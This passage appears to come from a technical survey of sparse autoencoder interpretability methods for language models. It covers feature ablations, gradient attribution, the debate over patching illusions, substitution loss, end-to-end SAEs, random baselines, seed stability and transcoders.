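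One experiment subtracted the contribution of each single-token feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and averaged the change in its token's logit. The controls were other features of similar strength from the same SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven full-depth combinations of model and SAE family, deleting single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did, after correction for the number of tests.

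| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose token roughly kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
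| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

The drops in the token's logit are consistent but often tiny. For Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, the median change was −0.0024, compared with −0.00006 for the controls. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.0024 lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of one percent. Features for numbers had a larger effect, with an average drop of 0.52. Among features for ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the total, only 13% moved the logit by more than 0.1.

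The selection picks features whose decoder vectors point towards the token, so subtracting one might lower the token's logit whatever role the feature has in the model. Cho and colleagues therefore compared these features with the best-aligned features that were not single-token ones. Removing the single-token features still lowered the logit more in eight of the nine layers tested. But almost no controls are equally aligned, and in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B the best available ones lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so some of the effect there is probably due to alignment alone.

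The effect of deleting a feature also depends on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early deletions caused more disruption in the layers that followed, which Cho and colleagues measured with the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate activation into token scores as if it came from the last layer. They conclude that early features spread their influence through the network while late features act on the output directly. That fits the Gemma models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the average drop was largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and only 0.11 by layer 30.

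### Redundant features

The last column of the table shows what Cho and colleagues call recovery. They used the logit lens at the layer of the ablation to check whether the token's rank stayed within twice its former value, with some leeway for tokens near the top. The rank stayed within this limit for 96–98% of LlamaScope features. They interpret this as local redundancy, meaning that other features still carry the information after one is removed.

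"Recovery" is a slightly misleading word here, because it is measured at the same layer as the ablation, before any later part of the model could repair the damage. It shows that what remains of the activation still points towards the token. The deletion can still have an effect when recovery is high. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest recovery in the table and also the largest median drop in the logit, 0.37. This is possible because a token with a wide lead can keep its place even when its logit drops quite a lot.

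Redundancy of this kind can come entirely from the dictionary. Suppose a model outputs "Paris" whenever its activation along some direction exceeds 1, and on a certain text the value is 4. One SAE represents this with a single feature of strength 4, and another uses two features of strength 2 with the same decoder vector. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly. Deleting the single feature from the first SAE leaves 0, so the model no longer outputs "Paris", but deleting one feature from the second leaves 2, so it still does.

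The model itself can also be redundant, as in the earlier invented example where two neurons both signalled French text. Makelov and colleagues mention another possibility, known from research on whole model components. When an earlier component is removed, later ones that are normally inactive can become active and hide the effect of the removal. Removing single features cannot distinguish these cases from a feature the model never uses. Removing several related features together can help, because it leaves fewer copies.

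In a smaller experiment on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found the cleanest evidence that training matters. They compared TopK SAEs with the same number of features but different limits on how many could be active at once.

| Features allowed per token | Average change in the token's logit |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.152 |
| 50 | −0.094 |
| 75 | −0.060 |
| 100 | −0.036 |

When the limit is tighter, fewer features are active at once and each one has a larger effect. The model and the layer are the same in every row, so the fourfold difference comes from the dictionary. The correlation across individual TopK features was weak, so this is a pattern in averages. JumpReLU SAEs, which have no fixed limit, showed no such trend.

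The effect of deleting a feature for a particular word also varies between the Gemma Scope and BatchTopK families. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. The number of later layers that a deletion disturbed matched closely in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, but in 29% of pairs for function words.

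The broader claim about LlamaScope is less secure. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference between SAE families to how the SAEs were trained, but every LlamaScope SAE in the full-depth tests belongs to Llama-3.1-8B or the DeepSeek model, and the others belong to Gemma models. The 96–98% could therefore reflect the language models as much as the SAEs. The choice of SAE clearly matters on a single model, since recovery on Gemma-3-1B was 90.8% with Gemma Scope and 68.4% with BatchTopK, but it is unclear how much of the LlamaScope result that choice explains.

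### Strongly active features and influential features

Researchers who want to explain a behaviour cannot ablate every feature by hand, so they usually start with features whose activations correlate with it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether this method finds the features with the largest effects.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical test of feature importance selected 39 features for this kind of task. Deleting the first-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although it altered the activation four times as much as deleting the 23rd-ranked one. Deleting the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues picked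 this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that such effects can occur but not how common they are.

A smaller example in their paper shows why such cases are possible. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that always equal each other, and the output equals the second coordinate. Adding 1 to the first coordinate doesn't change the output, but a regression on that coordinate implies that doing so would raise the output by 1, because the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly. More text won't correct this error, because the two coordinates are always equal on ordinary inputs.

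The model's gradients contain the missing information. For an intervention that changes the activation H by Δ(H), Guo and colleagues define its attribution as

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

where F is the output, here the log-probability of the correct answer, ∇F is its gradient and E is the average over prompts. In the example the gradient is (0, 1), so the attribution for adding 1 to the first coordinate is correctly 0.

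Guo and colleagues compared gradient-based attribution with regression on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at one layer of each, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. Among ablations that changed the output, attribution predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. The regression did so in 17–35%, which is worse than random guessing. Its score was so low partly because a prediction of no change was counted as wrong. The regression used only the final token, so it predicted no change for the many features that were active only on earlier tokens.

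Comparing selected features avoids that problem. Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten features per task and then ablated them on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, the features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. In three of the four models, they also had a larger effect than those chosen by the importance test from the "Turkish" example. Attribution is less reliable for large changes because it uses gradients, which describe small ones. When Guo and colleagues steered a feature at five times its highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half.

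Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reached a compatible conclusion about steering. As Hoang and colleagues summarise their work, some SAE features mainly capture patterns in the input, while others have an understandable effect on the output, and how well steering works depends on which kind is used.

Activation can still help identify features that affect a model's output. Hoang and colleagues looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, across many different wordings. One task gave the model a set of trigger words with a label for each combination, then asked for the label that fitted a new list. Removing nine such features from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the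 controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. The difference was small for a ReLU SAE on a copying task, where accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

These groups of features clearly matter to the tasks, but it is hard to say how any one of them affects the output. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and checked whether the logits changed in the same direction each time. Only three of the 239 selections across the tasks and SAEs had one consistent direction. They repeated the analysis with features that an intervention-based method had linked to the country a city is in, for which a stable effect seems more likely. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, 25 (about 0.2%) had a consistent direction.

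That result counts against using the features for steering, but not necessarily against the features themselves. If a feature helps copy a word from earlier in the prompt, removing it should affect the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, even though its function is the same in both. The count also depends on Hoang and colleagues' thresholds, and many features fitted none of their categories. Still, a feature can have a clear description and a real effect that nobody could predict from that description.

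In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) report a more discouraging result. Hierarchical Reasoning Models are small networks (27 million parameters) that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state instead of writing out their reasoning. Rodrigues and Kang trained SAEs on that state and removed either the 50 most active features or 50 random ones.

| Task | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed |
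|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, cell accuracy | −3.63 points | −3.40 points |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 points | −3.35 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, cell colour accuracy | +1.27 points | +1.28 points |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the model's computation is distributed and does not depend on a small set of features. They also trained a version of the Sudoku model with gradients that covered more of its repeated updates, to check whether the usual training shortcut had caused the result. Removing the top 50 features from this version lowered performance by 29.64 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 29.63.

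A simpler explanation for such close agreement may be the SAE's reconstruction error. The intervention, as described, encodes the state, sets the chosen features to zero and decodes what is left, without restoring that error. The result is then compared with the untouched model, so if the error causes most of the damage, the losses will be about the same whichever features are removed. Many randomly chosen features may also be inactive on a given puzzle, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A run with the full reconstruction and no features removed would help to separate these explanations. Without that comparison, the numbers are weak evidence that top-ranked and random features matter equally.

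### When a successful intervention misleads

Most of the problems described so far make a feature look less important than it is or leave its effect unclear. An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, and Makelov and colleagues explain how this happens with patching.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, they measure the activations from two inputs along v and change the second to match the first:

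x_patched = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and later layers depend only on h₂. The activation is (1, 0) when a concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, so the model computes the concept but never uses it.

Suppose we patch from (1, 0) into (0, 0) along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have components 1/√2 and 0 along v, so the patch adds (1/√2)·(1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate, h₂, rises from 0 to 0.5 and the output changes. On ordinary inputs h₂ stays at 0 whether or not the concept is present, so the patch misleadingly suggests that v carries the concept to the later layers.

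The direction v combines two others, h₁ and h₂, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected and dormant. The activation along h₁ varies with the concept but has no effect. The activation along h₂ normally doesn't vary, but would have an effect if it did. Patching along v uses the variation along h₁ to change the activation along h₂.

They argue that the neurons inside an MLP are especially prone to this. An MLP often has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron space have no effect when the second matrix maps the neurons back to the residual stream. Activations along some of these dimensions will differ between any two prompts, which leaves many disconnected directions to combine with a dormant one.

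In the main test, GPT-2 small read sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it had to name the recipient. An optimiser searched one MLP for a direction that would change the model's answer when patched. It found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

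Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed the search method in question. They focus on Makelov and colleagues' test for an illusion, which is to remove from v the part that the next matrix maps to zero and then patch again. If the effect mostly disappears, Makelov and colleagues call the original direction illusory.

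Wu and colleagues apply this test to a toy network from the original paper. For input x, the network's three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard h₃ as the correct place to intervene. The direction (0, 0, 1), which changes only h₃, is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5 along the full direction but only 1.8 along the remainder. The test therefore rejects a direction that is agreed to be correct.

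This is a good objection to the test, but the original problem remains, as we can see by working through the same network with an illusory direction.

| Direction patched, from x = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden values after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches produce exactly the intended output. The first sets h₃ to 5, which is its normal value when the input is 5. The second sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is normally 0 on every input. The two patches are equally good for controlling the network, but only the first follows the route that the network uses, and the output alone doesn't reveal this difference.

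Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP directions changed the predicted name as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much patching changed the difference between the two names' logits, which can shift considerably without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues consider 4% a failure to find any relevant structure. This is a fair criticism of the effect's strength, but it doesn't show how often such directions mislead researchers in practice.

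SAE features should be less vulnerable than directions found by searching for an effect. If the activation is (1, 0), a decoder vector along (1, 0) can reconstruct it exactly, while one along (1, 1)/√2 gives at best (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5. Training therefore penalizes decoder vectors that add something to h₂ when h₂ doesn't vary, but it barely penalizes a slight tilt. With a decoder vector of (0.995, 0.1), a feature of strength 1 adds 0.1 to h₂, which may be too little to matter. At 30 times that strength, about what Conmy and Nanda used for their angry completions, it adds 3. Picking the few features with the largest effects from a dictionary of many thousands also reintroduces some of the search for effects that SAE training avoids.

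Researchers can guard against this by checking how an intervention changes the output as well as the change itself, in particular whether the values that later layers receive after the intervention also occur on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues ran more detailed checks of this kind on a direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that also encodes the order of the names, and the direction passed them.

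## Tests of whole dictionaries: substituted reconstructions and baselines

Experiments on single features cannot reveal what an SAE has left out, because researchers can only ablate features that its dictionary contains. To look for omissions, they replace the activation with the SAE's whole reconstruction on every token and measure the substitution loss.

This substitution test detects the failure in the earlier example, where the dictionary explained 99% of the variance but dropped the only direction that later layers use. If the model's prediction loss barely rises, the reconstruction holds enough information for the model to predict ordinary text about as well as before.

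### Limits of the substitution test

The later layers receive only the sum of the active features, so the test cannot show that the individual features are the right units. For example, a dictionary for the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small could have two features per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values. It would reconstruct every activation exactly and have zero substitution loss, yet its features would just be the raw coordinates. Only its lack of sparsity would count against it, since about 768 of its 1,536 features would be active on every token. A good substitution result is therefore evidence about individual features only when few of them are active, and the "red square" example showed that sparsity can favour the wrong units.

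Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with replacing the activation by zeros:

loss recovered = (L_zeros − L_SAE) / (L_zeros − L_original)

Measuring loss recovered against a zero baseline can make a poor reconstruction look good, because zeros do so much damage. For example, if the original loss is 3 and rises to 13 with zeros but to 3.5 with the SAE, the loss recovered is 95%. Yet with that rise of 0.5, the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by 39%.

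The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" and "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 each, and after the substitution it gives "Paris" and "Tokyo" 0.5 each. If the next token is "Paris", the loss is the same. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens, so it would reflect the change.

### Errors that do more damage than random ones

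In 2024 Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2 small's activations with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Over 2 million tokens, residual-stream reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so the sparsity penalty's tendency to shrink activations was not the cause.

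This suggests that SAEs lose information the model uses, but random errors may be too easy a comparison. Gurnee suggested that activations may occupy only some of the available dimensions and that later layers may be mostly insensitive to the rest. Much of a random error would then have little effect. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. If later layers were equally sensitive to 45% of the dimensions and insensitive to the others, an error confined to the sensitive dimensions would do about 2.2 times the damage of a random one. A ratio of 4.5 would require them to be insensitive to 78% of the dimensions. SAE errors therefore fall in directions that matter more than average, but this could happen without the SAE missing any particular feature.

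*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) offers a partial explanation of Gurnee's result. About half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its length, can be predicted linearly from the original activation. Larger SAEs also mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. The paper proposes that some of the remaining, nonlinear error is "introduced error", which comes from the SAE itself and not from the model's representation. In support of this, the nonlinear part seems to contain fewer features that a better SAE could still learn than the linear part does.

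If this is right, substitution loss may be high because the dictionary lacks features the model uses or because it adds errors of its own. Either way, anyone who studies only the features will miss some of what determines the output. Braun and colleagues point to earlier measurements in which a significant amount of the causal effect passed through the reconstruction error rather than the SAE's features.

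### Training an SAE on the model's output

Braun and colleagues' solution was to make the substitution test part of training. Their end-to-end SAE has the same architecture as an ordinary one, but its loss no longer rewards an accurate reconstruction of x. It compares the model's output distribution y with the distribution ŷ that results from putting SAE(x) in place of x:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

Here φ has the same role as λ in the ordinary loss. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that worsen the model's predictions by roughly the same amount. A feature counts as "in use" if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

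| Training | L0 | Features in use | Substitution loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, plus matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the model's predictions equally well. At equal L0, the end-to-end SAE's substitution loss was less than 45% of the ordinary one's. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice the training data made no noticeable difference. This is good evidence that ordinary SAEs use much of their limited capacity to represent things that matter little to the output, as the argument from the training loss predicts. The experiments used GPT-2 small and a model with a million parameters, both tiny by current standards.

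However, an end-to-end SAE can preserve the output while using different hidden units from the original network. In the toy network from the dispute about patching, the hidden values are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. An end-to-end SAE could replace the hidden values with (0, x/2, 0). The output would still be x, so the KL term would be zero, and the SAE would need only one feature. But that feature would affect the output only through h₂, which is always 0 in the original network.

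Braun and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The end-to-end SAE moved the activations at every later layer much further from the original ones than the ordinary SAE did. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different features, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same output. To discourage such detours, the researchers added a penalty for differences between the original and altered activations at all later layers. SAEs trained with this penalty (the last row of the table) kept most of the gain in sparsity, matched the original activations in later layers about as well as ordinary SAEs did, and learned similar features from different starting points.

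The added penalty is a sensible safeguard, but it works only if the detour changes later activations. In the toy network, it would help if some later layer stored 2h₂ and h₃ separately before adding them, but if the next layer computes only their sum, both routes produce the same activations from then on. Braun and colleagues also acknowledge that matching later activations may bring back features that matter less to the output.

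For *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), researchers tried a less compute-intensive version on Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs on 500 million tokens, adding the KL term only for the last 25 million, and compared the results with full end-to-end training. The paper's subtitle, "A Short Finetune Is All You Need", gives its conclusion. If a short finetune is enough, an SAE can learn most of its features by ordinary reconstruction and still reach a low substitution loss. Once training includes the KL term, a good score on the same measure is no longer independent evidence that the model uses the SAE's features.

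### Dictionaries with random parts

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad dictionary would get. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three deliberately handicapped versions:

- In the **frozen decoder** version, the decoder vectors stay at random values and the rest of the SAE trains normally.
- In the **frozen encoder** version, the encoder vectors stay at random values, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
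- In the **soft-frozen decoder** version, each decoder vector can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

They trained all of them on the same 500 million tokens and scored them in several ways. *Sparse probing* measures how well the single best feature for a concept, such as a text's language, identifies that concept, with 0.5 as chance. *Causal editing* tests whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still knows that people there speak French. An optimiser chooses which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and the score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over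 three training runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. In the substitution test, the frozen versions did modestly worse than fully trained SAEs, and the soft-frozen ones came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

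That conclusion seems right, but saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The headline comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

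The causal editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5, which is what an edit that changed nothing would score by failing completely on the target fact and preserving all the others. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level and the frozen decoder only 0.05, so learning the decoder directions matters a great deal. In the other two layers, even fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Hardly any editing succeeded there, so the baselines' similar scores are weak evidence that they match trained SAEs.

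The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE at causal editing, but it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has essentially no chance of lying within the allowed range of any random starting vector. But a decoder vector can still turn a long way towards a feature without reaching it. With a limit of 0.8, it can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit to 0.95 lowers that maximum similarity to about 0.3, yet the causal editing score fell only to 0.681. So a rough approximation to a useful direction may be enough to edit the model.

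Successful editing with a chosen group of features doesn't show that each feature matches a unit of the model, because the optimiser can combine many imprecise directions until their sum produces the intended edit. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Transformers with random weights

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions at the start of training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In another control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

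In Pythia-6.9B, the automated interpretability scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models.

Features in trained models responded to an increasingly varied set of tokens in later layers, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. A feature for a single word is easy to describe, so it scores well even in a random model, which has learned nothing about the word.

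The researchers suggest that an SAE could still be accurately describing a very simple computation. Text is already sparse, since most words and concepts are rare, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. This explanation seems plausible, and it limits what the experiment can show about causal relevance. A random transformer's output still depends on its input tokens, so removing a single-word feature could well change that output. The experiment shows that a good description is poor evidence of *learned* computation, but whether the model's output depends on the feature is a separate question. Substitution loss is uninformative here because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE.

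### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

If a model had one definite set of features and SAEs reliably found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using pairs of TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only their random starting weights differing. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

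SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. The amount of disagreement therefore depends heavily on the kind of SAE.

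The model may have more features than any one dictionary can hold, so that each SAE finds a different selection of real ones. Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. But some features must be much easier to find again than others, because random selection would leave far fewer unshared features than have been found. If each SAE drew its features at random from one large pool, and any two shared 42%, a feature from the first would be missing from eight others with a probability of 0.58⁸, or about 1%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

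Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined that difference across several models, layers and SAE designs. They found that features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. This is the best available defence of SAEs against the seed results, because the features that matter most to the output also recur across different SAEs.

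Gerasimov and colleagues add that unstable features are not simply noise. Different SAEs may divide the same small region of activation space in different ways. Suppose a model represents something as a point in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three decoder vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can reconstruct every point using nonnegative activations. But the closest vectors from the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's method would count none of the vectors as shared. The model might well use the plane without its computation favouring either set of directions.

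Agreement between seeds doesn't establish that the model uses a feature either. Two SAEs trained on the same activations could both learn the prominent but unused direction from the earlier example, because explaining its variance would lower both SAEs' reconstruction error. Conversely, functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility", according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up activation space, without assuming that they are a complete list of what the model uses.

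### Comparison with features built from known variables

Researchers can build a reference dictionary by hand for a task they already understand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for the task about Mary and John, in which GPT-2 small has to name the recipient. Earlier research had found that the model relies on three variables: the recipient's name, the giver's name (which appears twice) and the order in which the two names first appear.

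The supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each variable. The vector for the recipient "Mary" is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average gives a reconstruction â of the activation a. This dictionary is a standard for judging SAEs, even if their features point in different directions from its vectors.

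The comparison includes a test that ordinary substitution lacks. Replacing a with â checks whether the reconstruction is *sufficient* for the task. To check whether it is also *necessary*, Makelov and colleagues remove it and leave only the average activation ā and the reconstruction error:

a′ = ā + (a − â)

Suppose the activation contains two copies of Mary's name, and the SAE reconstructs one while the other remains in the reconstruction error. The substitution test would give a good result, because one copy is enough. In the necessity test, the model would still answer correctly using the other copy. The SAE would have found usable information, but not everything the model relies on.

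Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on sentences from the task and others on general web text. Both kinds contained interpretable features for the task. Some of those trained on the task also let the researchers edit the names or their order about as well as the supervised dictionary did. Newer designs such as TopK performed best. Successful edits are stronger evidence of causal relevance than a low substitution loss, because they changed variables that the model was already known to use. The researchers also noticed that SAEs tend to favour features with large activations and to split what looks like one concept into many.

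Editing succeeded with SAEs trained on a narrow set of sentences, for one task in a small model from 2019. The method also needs a good list of variables in advance, and not every plausible list gave a good approximation of the activations. That restricts it to behaviour that researchers have already worked out by other means, whereas people usually use SAEs when they don't yet know the variables.

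## How transcoders trace computation through an MLP

Researchers look for circuits to learn how a model computes one feature from others. Each link in a circuit is a causal claim that an earlier feature helped activate a later one. Transcoders make these links much easier to calculate through an MLP, but the calculated links describe the transcoder, and they describe the original MLP only if the two work in the same way.

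### Why links between SAE features change with the text

Suppose researchers train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output. To estimate how much an input feature contributed to an output feature, they can multiply the input feature's activation, z, by the rate at which the output feature's activation, z′, changes with it. Dunefsky and colleagues write this as

z (dz′/dz) = z (dz′/dy)(dy/dz)

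where y is the MLP's activation. The factor dy/dz depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active, so it changes from one text to the next.

Their question about Polish surnames is easier to follow with an invented MLP of two neurons. Let p be the activation of a Polish surname feature, e that of an English surname feature and c that of a feature for sports reports. The output feature adds the two neurons together:

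z′ = ReLU(p − c) + ReLU(e)

| Text | p | e | c | z′ | dz′/dp | Attribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surname in a novel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Polish surname in a sports report | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English surname in a sports report | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who tested only the novel would conclude that Polish surnames activate the output feature. That is true in the novel, but the test doesn't show that Polish surnames fail to activate the feature in sports reports, or that English surnames also activate it. Patching has the same limitation. Averaging the attribution over the three texts gives 0.67, which is wrong for all of them.

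With two neurons, we can read the answer from the equation, but this isn't possible with the 3,072 neurons in each of GPT-2 small's MLPs.

### The attribution formula

A transcoder avoids this problem because its features take the place of the neurons. Take a feature in a later transcoder, with encoder vector e′ and bias b′. Its activation is

z′ = ReLU(e′ · x′ + b′)

where x′ is the residual stream at that layer. As long as the feature is active, ReLU changes nothing and we can ignore it. Because the residual stream is a sum, the dot product e′ · x′ splits into one term for each earlier part of the model. The term for an earlier MLP is e′ · MLP(x). If that MLP's transcoder is a good approximation, we can substitute the transcoder's output, which is a sum of decoder vectors d_i multiplied by feature activations z_i, plus a constant bias:

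e′ · MLP(x) ≈ Σ z_i (d_i · e′) + constant

The contribution of a single earlier feature is therefore

z_i × (d_i · e′)

The activation z_i depends on the text, but the dot product is the same for every text because it depends only on the weights of the two transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues call this second factor input-invariant.

The toy transcoder from the first section shows how the terms add up. The MLP's input was (−1.2, 1.6) and its true output was (1.0, 1.2). One feature, with the decoder vector (0.5, 0.5), was active at 2.0, so the predicted output was (1.0, 1.0). Suppose a later feature has the encoder vector (0.8, 0.6) and a bias of −1, and no other part of the model writes to the residual stream between the MLP and that feature.

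| Source | Vector it adds to the residual stream | Contribution to the later feature |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the MLP | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| Transcoder feature | 2.0 × (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 × 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Transcoder's error | (0, 0.2) | 0.12 |
| Later feature's bias | – | −1 |
| Total | | 0.52 |

On a text where the earlier feature is active at 0.5, its contribution is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The factor of 0.7 is the same for every text. To find out whether English surnames also activate a later feature, researchers can calculate this factor for every earlier feature, without running any text through the model, and see which ones have high or negative values.

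A feature's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose an earlier feature contributes 1.4 to a later feature's total, which is 0.52 before ReLU. Removing the earlier feature would lower the total to −0.88, which ReLU turns into 0, so the later feature's activation would fall by only 0.52.

The MLP's nonlinearity remains in the transcoder, in the rule that determines when each feature is active. That rule may differ from the MLP's own.

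### From single links to circuits

Features also influence later tokens through attention heads. For each pair of tokens, a head calculates an attention score s, which determines how much information it copies from one to the other. It transforms what it copies with a fixed matrix, W. If the earlier feature is active on the token the head copies from, its contribution through that head is

z_i × s × (W d_i · e′)

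This has two factors that depend on the text, the activation and the attention score, and one that does not.

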